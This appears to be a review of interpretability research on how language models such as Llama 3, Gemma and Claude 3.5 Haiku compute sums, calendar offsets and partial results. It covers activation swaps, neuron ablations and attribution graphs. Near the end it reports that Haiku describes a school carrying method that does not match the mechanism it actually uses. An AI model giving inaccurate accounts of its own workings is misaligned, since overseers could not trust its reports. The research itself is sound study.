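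The researcher first writes down how the answer should depend on the quantity. Each training example is a pair of prompts, a base and a source, together with the answer that the base would have if it took the quantity's value from the source. With the model's own weights frozen, the search then learns a small set of directions in the activation, k of them, all at right angles to one another. It changes the activation of the base only along these directions:

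new activation = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

R is the matrix whose k columns are the learned directions. Rᵀh gives the activation's position along each of them, so the formula replaces the base's positions with the source's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Training adjusts R to make the model give the predicted answer as often as possible. The researcher then tries the swap on new pairs, and the success rate is the share of pairs for which the model gives exactly the predicted answer. A high rate means that these directions are enough to control the answer, although a search this flexible may also find directions that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

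In *Beyond the Readout* (October 2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model that also reads images. They gave it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, as text or as a picture, and required a direct answer. They looked for the result in 22 learned dimensions of the 3,840-dimensional activation in layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer.

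When the problems were given as text, swapping the 22 dimensions made the model write the other problem's full answer in 83.1% of additions and 86.2% of subtractions. When they were given as pictures, the rates were 74.7% and 69.3%. For example, with 17+14 as the base and 17+35 as the source, the model will usually answer 52 instead of 31. These rates are high for such a small part of the activation, but the swapped quantity is the final result, close to the end of the network, so a model that had just looked up 52 would behave the same way.

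Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so Juan and colleagues separated the 22 dimensions into 9 that directly affect the next digit and 13 that the output step can't read. They then combined the first group from a problem with the answer 52 with the second group from a problem with the answer 57. In 69.2% of such cases the model wrote the second number, 57, so it must have had both digits ready before it wrote the first. However, the 13 hidden dimensions had the same arrangement when the model was only asked to repeat a number. They seem to hold a number until the model needs it, wherever the number came from.

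They also checked how much of the effect comes from circles like those in the helix account. The 11 learned directions closest to such circles produced about 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, while the corresponding 11 in Gemma produced about 23%. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description of numbers may therefore fit the models they studied better than it fits some newer ones.

Juan and colleagues also looked for partial results in multiplication. To calculate 48×9, for example, we can multiply 8 by 9 to get 72, write 2 and carry 7, then add 7 to 4×9 to get 43, which gives 432. Swapping these quantities controlled Gemma's answers less well than swapping a sum did, and the effects were spread over more layers. The second quantity, 43, had a weak effect that lasted through the later layers. When the researchers chose pairs of products with the same last two digits, they could change this quantity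 almost perfectly by a measure of the quantity alone, but the model gave the complete predicted answer much less often. Because 43 is 432 without its last digit, swapping it is hard to distinguish from swapping most of the answer. The first quantity, 72, would be a better test. Its effect peaked around layer 36, but swapping it also controlled the answer less well than swapping a sum did.

### From August to February by way of 14

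Calendar questions can involve an intermediate number that differs from both the inputs and the answer. A model asked which month is six months after August could retrieve February directly. Language models represent the months in a circle, so it could also move six places around that circle. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes 14 as an intermediate result. They tested the model on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

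The first experiment used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting point or the interval in the calendar questions worked over 95% of the time. For example, when October from "six months after October" replaced April in "two months after April", the model answered December. Right after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while the rate for swapping the answer was close to 100%. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

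This narrowed down the location, but the swaps still involved only inputs and answers. Moving activations between tasks gave stronger evidence. If the model represents 14 at layer 18, then an activation from "6+8=" should make it answer February to any question about months. The transferred activation produced this answer about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks.

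The researchers also did the reverse, inserting activations from month questions into unrelated additions. An activation from "six months after August" should produce 14 (6 + 8). In over 60% of cases the model gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, such as 114, and it never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations produced different numbers. When the activation came from a month question that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", it still produced the correct sum, in this case 30, in 63% of swaps. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

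If Llama had stored February as the answer for August plus six months, it would not need 14 as a partial result. These swaps are strong evidence that it doesn't retrieve most such answers whole. They don't show how it gets from 8 and 6 to 14, which is the whole answer in an ordinary addition. To learn about that step, we have to look at the parts of the model that carry it out.

#### The 28 shared neurons

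Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the layer, that write mainly into the directions they had found for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead kept the 28 and set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Many of the 28 also met the threshold for the calendar tasks, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays.

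The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even though weekdays, months and hours repeat every 7, 12 and 24. One neuron with a period of 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. Two other neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Setting only those two to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbors, for example from 14 to 13 and 15. Within each group, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector whose direction gives the sum's position in that group's cycle.

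A table that gave each sum its own neuron would need thousands of neurons for 10,000 pairs, so these 28 neurons can't be such a table. They also respond alike to 6+7 and 16+17, whether the question is about hours, months or plain numbers. This is close to what we would expect if the model applies one rule to the values of the operands.

There is also some evidence about how the neurons add angles. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation, and the trigonometric identities require such products. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading for the starting point and the other for the interval. But in ordinary addition, both readings responded to both operands in all 28 neurons. The study doesn't show that the neurons carry out the identities, and in ordinary addition the operands may have begun to mix before layer 18.

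Each neuron also supplies what could be called a partial fact, such as "the sum is even", so it matters whether the contributions lead to the right sum for every pair of operands. When only the 28 neurons were left in the layer's MLP, most of the new errors involved two large operands. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold may have excluded neurons with longer periods. If it did, the errors are little evidence about how the complete mechanism works.

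The researchers also tried to set the sum directly by moving the activation to a new position on each dial. In "four months after March", for instance, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on all the tasks, but they had to scale up the signal tenfold. They suggest that the dials alone may not be enough to override what later layers do. The results come from one model, and how it converts 14 into February is still unknown. It can't simply be dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder, since it does poorly on such problems when they are written as arithmetic.

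### Inner results and carries

Solving a longer expression such as 3+(6−2) involves an intermediate result, in this case 4, before the final answer of 7. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for such results mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, which they prompted to give only the final answer. They took an activation from one layer, inserted it at the equals sign of "0+(0−0)=" and let the model finish. If it answered 4, the activation must have contained the intermediate result.

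The operands were readable at their own positions, but inner and final results appeared only at the last token, from around layer 31. So the model doesn't calculate the bracketed part when it reaches the closing parenthesis. For 9 of the 32 forms of expression in the study, including (a+b)+c and a+(b−c), the inner result became more readable from layer to layer, then less readable as the final result became more so. In 16 other forms, the inner and final results became more readable together, and in the remaining 7 the inner result's readability hardly changed. Li and colleagues take the first pattern to mean that the model uses the inner result to reach the final one, and they conclude that neither memory nor reasoning quite describes what the model does.

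To check this, they replaced the outputs of two sets of 32 attention heads with outputs from an altered prompt, using expressions of the form (a−b)+(c−d), which have two inner results. The first set contains the heads that matter most to the layer-33 MLP, where the inner results mainly appear. The second contains those that matter most to the layer-36 MLP, and the final result is mostly readable from that layer on. The table shows how often they could then read each result.

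| Heads disrupted | First inner result (%) | Second inner result (%) | Final result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 36 | 81 |
| The 32 that matter most to layer 33 | 27 | 21 | 26 |
| The 32 that matter most to layer 36 | 47 | 42 | 21 |

Disrupting the second set left the inner results intact but spoiled the final one. Disrupting the first set spoiled all three, as we would expect if the final result depends on the inner ones. But a model that worked out the answer from all four operands in one step would also fail, because the two most important heads in the first set carry b and d to the last token. A more convincing test would have been to replace an inner result of 4 with another value, such as 6, and see whether the answer to 3+(6−2) became 9, but Li and colleagues didn't replace inner results with chosen values.

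Other studies have found partial results in the middle of the network. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the model's output step to each layer as it processed "(8+4)\*2=" and found 12 among the top predictions before the final answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) used distributed alignment search on sums of three numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. In many of the middle layers, the model partly represented several quantities, and which ones depended on the numbers being added. If this finding holds, a search for one partial result may find it in only some of the sums.

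A probe can also read a partial result that the model doesn't use. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) points out that a probe can't distinguish between a model that worked out a+b on its way to a+b−c and one that worked out the answer and then added c back. The study used story problems in which someone has some stickers, receives more and then loses some, so the text never gives a+b. It tested a looped model, which runs the same layers several times before it answers.

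Here the researchers did replace the inner result, a+b. Swapping the part of the activation associated with it gave the predicted digit in only 1.7% of pairs, compared with 90% for the same kind of swap of the final answer. Swapping a−b, which the model has no reason to calculate, worked 3.2% of the time, so the inner result had less influence than an irrelevant quantity. In case the model had already finished its answer by the time of the swap, the researchers also held the inner result at a new value from the first loop to the third, starting before the answer forms. This changed the digit in about 4% of pairs, again less often than the same treatment of a−b.

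This result comes from a single unusual model, so it doesn't contradict what Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. But it weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues, because it shows that a model can contain a readable partial result that has almost no effect on its answer.

The carry is the most obvious intermediate quantity in a sum as simple as 36+59. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* contains the most careful search for it so far, using distributed alignment search as well as simpler activation swaps. Its pairs of four-digit sums avoided the problem in *MIB* as far as possible. A different carry into the tens or hundreds column would change only that digit of the answer, and the digit before it was the same in both sums. The swap learned by distributed alignment search gave exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of new pairs for one version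 of the model and 12.5% for another.

Like the failure of the simpler swaps, these low rates don't rule out a carry stored elsewhere in the model. The model in this study also writes out its working, so it may have less need to keep a carry in its activations than a model that answers directly. By contrast, *The Shape of Addition* changed the digit Qwen3-4B wrote by pushing its activations across the boundary between two carries. But it did this in the last layer, where a change of carry is again very hard to separate from a change of answer.

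## Neurons in Llama 3 that respond to patterns in the operands

If researchers can't find a carry inside a model, the model may not be adding column by column. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in Llama 3 8B as it answered prompts such as "226−68=". They found thousands that respond to simple patterns, such as an even first operand or a result between 150 and 180. They concluded that the model arrives at 158 by adding up many such responses, a mechanism they call a "bag of heuristics".

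### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

The researchers first located the circuit by activation patching, using 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly without worked examples. The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and every operand and answer was a single token.

When Llama 3 subtracts 68 from 226, the first MLP layer processes each number at its own position. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign: one in layer 16 for 226, one in layer 15 for 68, and one in layer 2 for the minus sign. From layer 16 onward, the MLPs at the equals sign raise the score of the answer, 158. Six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20.

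The share of the correct answer's score that this circuit keeps on its own, 96% on average, is its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none)

Here s is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. s_full is the value for the intact model, s_circuit is the value when everything outside the circuit is replaced with averages, and s_none is the value when the circuit is replaced as well. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. Faithfulness is still high when the correct answer scores just below a wrong one, so the average doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right.

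The researchers then patched single neurons and ranked them by their effect on the answer. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only the top 200 neurons, roughly 1.5%, in each of the later layers. They ranked the neurons separately for each operation because, on average, only 54% of the neurons that matter for at least one of two operations matter for both. They left the earlier MLP layers whole, so the test shows only that few neurons are needed in the second half of the network, where the answer first becomes readable.

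### Matching a neuron to a pattern

For each of these neurons, the researchers recorded the activation for every pair of operands and plotted it as a map, with one operand along each side. Many maps had clear stripes, blocks or grids. From these they drew up a list of patterns by hand:

| Kind of pattern | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
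| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digits | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | The hundreds digit is 1 and the units digit is 2 |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | 68−68, where the neuron raises the score of 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

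A program then compared every neuron with every pattern. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, matches the range from 150 to 180. The program tests this in four steps:

1. List the subtractions that fit the pattern. With operands up to 300, there are 4,216.
2. For every subtraction, multiply the neuron's activation by the amount its output favors the correct answer.
3. Take the 4,216 subtractions with the highest values.
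4. Count the subtractions that are on both lists. The neuron matches if they make up at least 60% of the list, or 2,530 subtractions.

For patterns in a single operand, such as "the first operand is even", the program skips the second step and uses only the activation. These neurons often pass information to later layers instead of making particular answers more likely.

For each operation, the program found at least one matching pattern for 91% of the 3,200 top neurons (200 in each of 16 layers). This share is hard to interpret because the list of patterns is long and some are much easier to match than others. A neuron that fired at random would score about 50% on the pattern for an even first operand, since half of all problems have one, but less than 10% on the range from 150 to 180.

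### How weak votes single out 158

No single neuron in this account determines the answer. Each one slightly raises the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. As a simplified example, suppose that four neurons fire for "226−68=" and each adds one point to every answer that fits:

| Pattern | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
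| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder of 3 after division by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder of 2 after division by 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the last neuron did not fire, 158 would still have the highest score, with three points. If the neuron for the tens digit did not fire either, 158 would tie with 168. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts.

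### Removing the neurons

To test whether the patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues set the activations of all the neurons that matched one pattern to zero. For "the first operand is even", they would compare accuracy on 100 prompts with an even first operand and 100 with an odd one. Accuracy on the prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most patterns, it fell less on the other prompts.

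The researchers say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't fire for every prompt that fits their pattern, and because the neurons for other patterns still make the right answer more likely.

In the second test, the researchers started from a single prompt, "226−68=". They listed all the patterns that fit the operands or the correct answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those patterns. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

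These results are strong evidence against the idea that each neuron stores one whole sum, like an entry in a table. If that were so, removing a neuron should make only one answer wrong, but removing these neurons causes errors in many answers that share a pattern.

The tests are less informative about whether the neurons do the subtraction. The second test uses the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove, so it removes many that raise the score of 158. Any model needs something that turns its result into a score for 158, whether it looked the result up in a table or followed a rule. Feucht and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 18 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B combines the operands of a sum. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, so it may be responding to a result that the model has already worked out.

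### Wrong answers and changes during training

On problems with operands up to 300, Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right. To find out why it failed on the rest, the researchers compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it got wrong.

The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of these neurons, which the researchers first suspected, does not explain the failures. However, the neurons' combined effect on the correct answer's score was slightly lower for the failed prompts, so the researchers attribute the failures to weak support for the right answer. This explanation is tentative because the difference was small and the comparison left out the support for wrong answers.

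To see when the patterns develop, the researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 (about 48 billion tokens) to the last step, 143,000. Of the neurons that matched a pattern in the last version, the share that already matched the same pattern rose gradually during training. In each version, the pattern neurons that would last until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all pattern neurons.

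Removing the matching neurons also severely harmed every version. Nikankin and colleagues take this as evidence that Pythia didn't start with a different method and later replace it. However, the final version got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so its training only shows how a weak model develops. A model that learns to add reliably might still move from loose rules to something more general.

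### Whether enough rules make a procedure

The researchers conclude that the models use "a combination of many memorized rules" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. This is a version of the account in which models combine partial facts. The removal tests are good evidence against whole-sum retrieval, but it is harder to tell whether the researchers are right to reject a general procedure.

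Part of the difficulty is that almost any mechanism can be described as a set of rules. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the idea that neural networks consist of heuristics but admits that "we can decompose basically anything" this way if the bag is large enough. A full addition table, for example, is a bag with one rule for each sum.

A much smaller set of neurons, each resembling one of the remainder neurons in Llama, could amount to a procedure that never fails for results from 0 to 1,000. Suppose a model had 31 neurons, one for each possible remainder after division by 7, 11 and 13. Three would fire for any given result, and together they would identify it, because 7×11×13 is 1,001. For example, 158 is the only number in this range that leaves remainders of 4, 4 and 2.

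Neurons that respond to patterns in the operands don't rule out a procedure. Better evidence against one is that these neurons often fail to fire when their pattern applies, and that Llama 3 makes scattered mistakes on small numbers. Both suggest that the model's set of rules has gaps.

The description of the neurons is also incomplete. A neuron can fire for results between 150 and 180 only if its input already contains some information about the difference between 226 and 68, and the description doesn't explain where that information comes from. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix account offers a rival description of that step.

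One way to test whether a model uses a set of rough rules is to look for errors that only such rules would produce. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, with questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone gives wrong answers for some inputs. If a model first converted both lengths to the same unit, its answers would depend only on the lengths. If it instead weighed the larger number (110) against the larger unit (meters), it would make mistakes when these cues favored different answers.

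The researchers fitted simple formulas to the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base and tested them on new questions. When the two lengths were nearly equal, a formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation in the model's preferences, while a formula that used the two lengths on a common scale explained less than 4%. The corresponding test for arithmetic would predict Llama's wrong answers from the patterns its neurons respond to.

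### Models that read single digits

Llama reads 226 as one token, while the methods people learn at school work on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a token for each digit might work differently.

But even models that read a multi-digit number as a single token seem to process its digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one column. A neuron for the units column should respond similarly to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211, since all three have 7+1 in that column. They then took the activations of all the neurons for one column from one sum and inserted them into a run on another. If the units neurons in a run on 123+456=579 are given their activations from 123+562=685, the model should answer 575.

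The table shows how often a swap changed the model's answer to exactly the predicted number.

| Model | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

Changing one digit without changing the others is good evidence that the model handles the columns at least partly separately. Some of the neurons also match the patterns on Nikankin's list. In Llama 3 8B, one units neuron responds to even results, and one hundreds neuron responds to results from 900 to 999. Based on a small, informal comparison, Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons may be fragments of a more orderly, digit-by-digit mechanism.

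These sums had no carries, but a digit-by-digit method must handle carries to work for every pair. In a separate test, the researchers copied the activations of the units neurons from a run on 347+415=762, where 7+5 produces a carry, into a run on 347+231=578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, the answer with the carry. The units neurons therefore seem to supply the last digit without the carry, so the model must handle the carry elsewhere.

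The neurons behave differently in Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit at a time. When it is about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, most of the neurons in its later layers respond to the hundreds column. Many respond to the tens column in a few layers, and no neurons passed the researchers' test for responding to the units column.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found the same contrast with probes. While Gemma and Mistral were generating the first digit of the answer, probes could read the last digit less than 24% of the time. In Llama 3, which has to produce all three digits at once, probes could read all of them. A pattern such as "the result ends in 8" can help Llama 3 produce 158, but Gemma doesn't seem to compute the 8 until later. So the particular patterns in Llama 3 depend on its tokens, though a model with single-digit tokens could still use a set of rough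 rules for each digit.

Training data may also affect whether a model relies on heuristics for arithmetic. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studied a small transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer, and found that the model represents the incoming carry at that space. The paper suggests that large pretrained models rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry. If so, the patterns in Llama are weak evidence of what a transformer could learn from better data.

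### The same neurons in code, stories and number words

A model that has one method for adding 36 and 59 should use it however the problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format, then selected those that ranked highly in all three.

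In Llama 3 8B, at most a few hundred neurons per layer were enough to keep faithfulness close to its maximum for addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness in all three formats, while removing random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention layers and the earlier MLPs intact, so the results apply only to the later MLPs.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved when they were written as code or a story but got wrong when they were written in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every format and fails when the circuit is in the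 wrong state.

The shared neurons help produce the answer in every format. The repairs don't show that these neurons caused the failures, because activations from these late layers already carry the correct answer. Copying those activations would probably fix the output even if the mistake happened much earlier, for example when attention copied the operands to the last token.

The neurons' roles also vary more across formats than the set of neurons does. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was only 30.6%. Partial matches were much more common. Accuracy on the same pairs of numbers also depended on the format. Llama 3.2 1B got 21% of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, but 73% when they were written as Python code.

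de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked whether activity in such a circuit predicts which problems a model will solve. They tested 13 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in numerals or in English, Spanish or Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

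To find the circuit, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping each neuron without actually doing every swap:

effect of neuron i ≈ (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

Here x is a prompt such as "44+22=" and x′ is the same prompt with the operator changed, "44−22=". The neuron's activation is aᵢ, and M measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to x over its answer to x′. The derivative is the rate at which this preference changes with aᵢ. The researchers defined the numeric circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest average effects on problems in numerals. For each problem in words, they added up the effects of these neurons.

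The total was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation with correctness in English was 0.38. The models almost always got the problem wrong when the numeric circuit had little effect, and were more likely to be right when it had a large effect, though they still often failed. Swapping the neurons' activations directly gave similar results, so the link doesn't depend on the approximation.

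A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness about as well in English and better in the other two languages, but the circuit added information that this measure lacked. A model probably doesn't have separate tables for "44+22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two" if it needs the same neurons to answer both correctly. It could still have one table that it uses after converting the words to numbers, and de Varda and colleagues say they can't infer from the shared neurons what those neurons compute.

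## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024, gets from the operands to the answer, which a list of important neurons doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and uses 36+59 as an example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then looked for the same mechanism in text without a plus sign.

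### A readable copy of the model

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a path from neuron to neuron hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLP layers. It has 30 million units, called features. Training penalizes the network for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active on an average token, and many of them have a recognizable meaning.

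The copy is imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they reuse Haiku's own attention patterns. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and their influence on one another:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The sum of these influences determines whether feature t fires. A program removes the parts of the graph that hardly affect the answer, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

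The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change the activation of some features in Haiku itself and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

Researchers usually work out what a feature means by reading texts on which it fires. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could be more exact. They ran every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99 and mapped each feature's activation at the equals sign, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. Each kind of feature has its own shape:

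| What makes the feature fire | Shape in the plot |
|---|---|
| One particular operand ends in 9 | Parallel stripes, ten numbers apart |
| One operand ends in 6 and the other in 9 | A regular grid of dots |
| One operand is near 36 and the other near 60 | A patch |
| The sum is near 92 | A broad diagonal band |
| The sum ends in 5 | Thin diagonal lines, ten numbers apart |
| The operands are 36 and 59 | A single dot |

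Whole-sum retrieval would need features like the one in the last row.

The researchers also used the plots to correct a mistake. When they had only ordinary text, they thought the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. The plot distinguishes the two because a feature for 6 and 9 fires for 36+59 but not for 37+58, which also equals 95.

### Two paths to 95

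In the graph for 36+59, one path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. These two paths and a third of medium precision activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and Haiku outputs 95.

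This method doesn't need a separate carry step. The estimate of 92 comes from the approximate sizes of 36 and 59, so it already includes the ten that a person would carry from 6+9. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to any estimate from 91 to 99.

Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature. On their account, Haiku has stored the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but it assembles the sum from this fact and others. There are only 55 such digit facts, ignoring the order of the digits, and the one for 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums. They found almost no features that represent a complete answer before the very last layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Haiku retrieves whole sums.

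They also explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature fires when its total input is above a threshold. Suppose a feature for sums of 5 received its input directly from the operands, and let f(1,4) be its total input for 1+4, measured from the threshold. Then:

f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)

The two sides are equal because they contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. Features for particular combinations of operands solve this problem.

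The argument assumes that neurons sum their inputs before applying a threshold, as Ameisen and colleagues say Haiku's do. Llama's neurons can avoid the constraint because they multiply two readings of the activation, so Llama may not need such features.

### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first answer, since 9+9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6+6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

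Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the operands weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

These interventions are strong evidence that Haiku handles size and last digit separately in this sum. If it looked up 95 as one stored answer, we would have no reason to expect the tens digit to stay the same when the last digit changed. The interventions are weaker evidence for each link in the graph, because the method almost guarantees that suppressing a feature will affect the features it feeds directly. The informative results are the effects on later features and on the answer.

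To see how Haiku adds beyond this one sum, Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between all the features that fire on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. They found the same arrangement throughout. For instance, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the feature for final digits 6 and 9 and from the one for 7 and 8. An 18-layer research model had similar but less precise features and got 98.6% of the sums right, while Haiku got 100%.

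The researchers describe what they found as a set of heuristics rather than "a coherent procedural program". These heuristics resemble the pattern neurons in Llama 3. But if Haiku never makes a mistake adding numbers below 100, its heuristics work as well as a general procedure in that range, and only tests on larger numbers could reveal a difference.

### The same digit fact in tables and citations

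Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 also fires in many texts that contain no written addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, where earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes, it fires when Haiku has to predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. It also fires in a business table where costs rise by about $9,000 a row and the cost after $26,880 is $35,820 (26 plus 9 is 35).

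The feature also fires on a citation of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36.

These examples show that the feature isn't an entry for the equation "36+59=" and doesn't depend on a plus sign. However, the feature might fire before a 5 in these texts without helping Haiku produce it. To check this, the researchers replaced the feature in the citation with the one for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9+9=18.

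This result rules out that Haiku only recalls the year from having read the same citation, but it doesn't show that Haiku calculates the whole year. The two preceding citations are from 1995 and 1996, so the model could copy the 199 from them and work out only the last digit. The graph also contains features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. Haiku therefore seems to combine remembered facts about the journal with its usual method of addition.

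Haiku can also use a stored sum as a step toward another answer. It completes the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4+5 push the model toward answering 9, but they also feed into features that use 9 in the multiplication. If this is right, the stored fact is more than a habit of writing 9 after certain text. The evidence is weaker than for the citation, because Lindsey and colleagues rely on the graph and don't report replacing the 9 with another number.

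### How Haiku explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59 and then asked how it had got 95. Haiku described the addition method taught in school, including carrying the 1, but the attribution graph for its answer of 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum alone.

The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training separately produced the method it uses to add. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it computes or retrieves an answer. Haiku's description is partly right, since the method it describes and the one it uses both involve a fact about 6 and 9. A carry could also be missing from the graph, which leaves out part of what the model does.

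### How far to trust the graph

The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. By their measure, the features do not reproduce 21.7% of the output of Haiku's MLPs. Without corrections, the copy of the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

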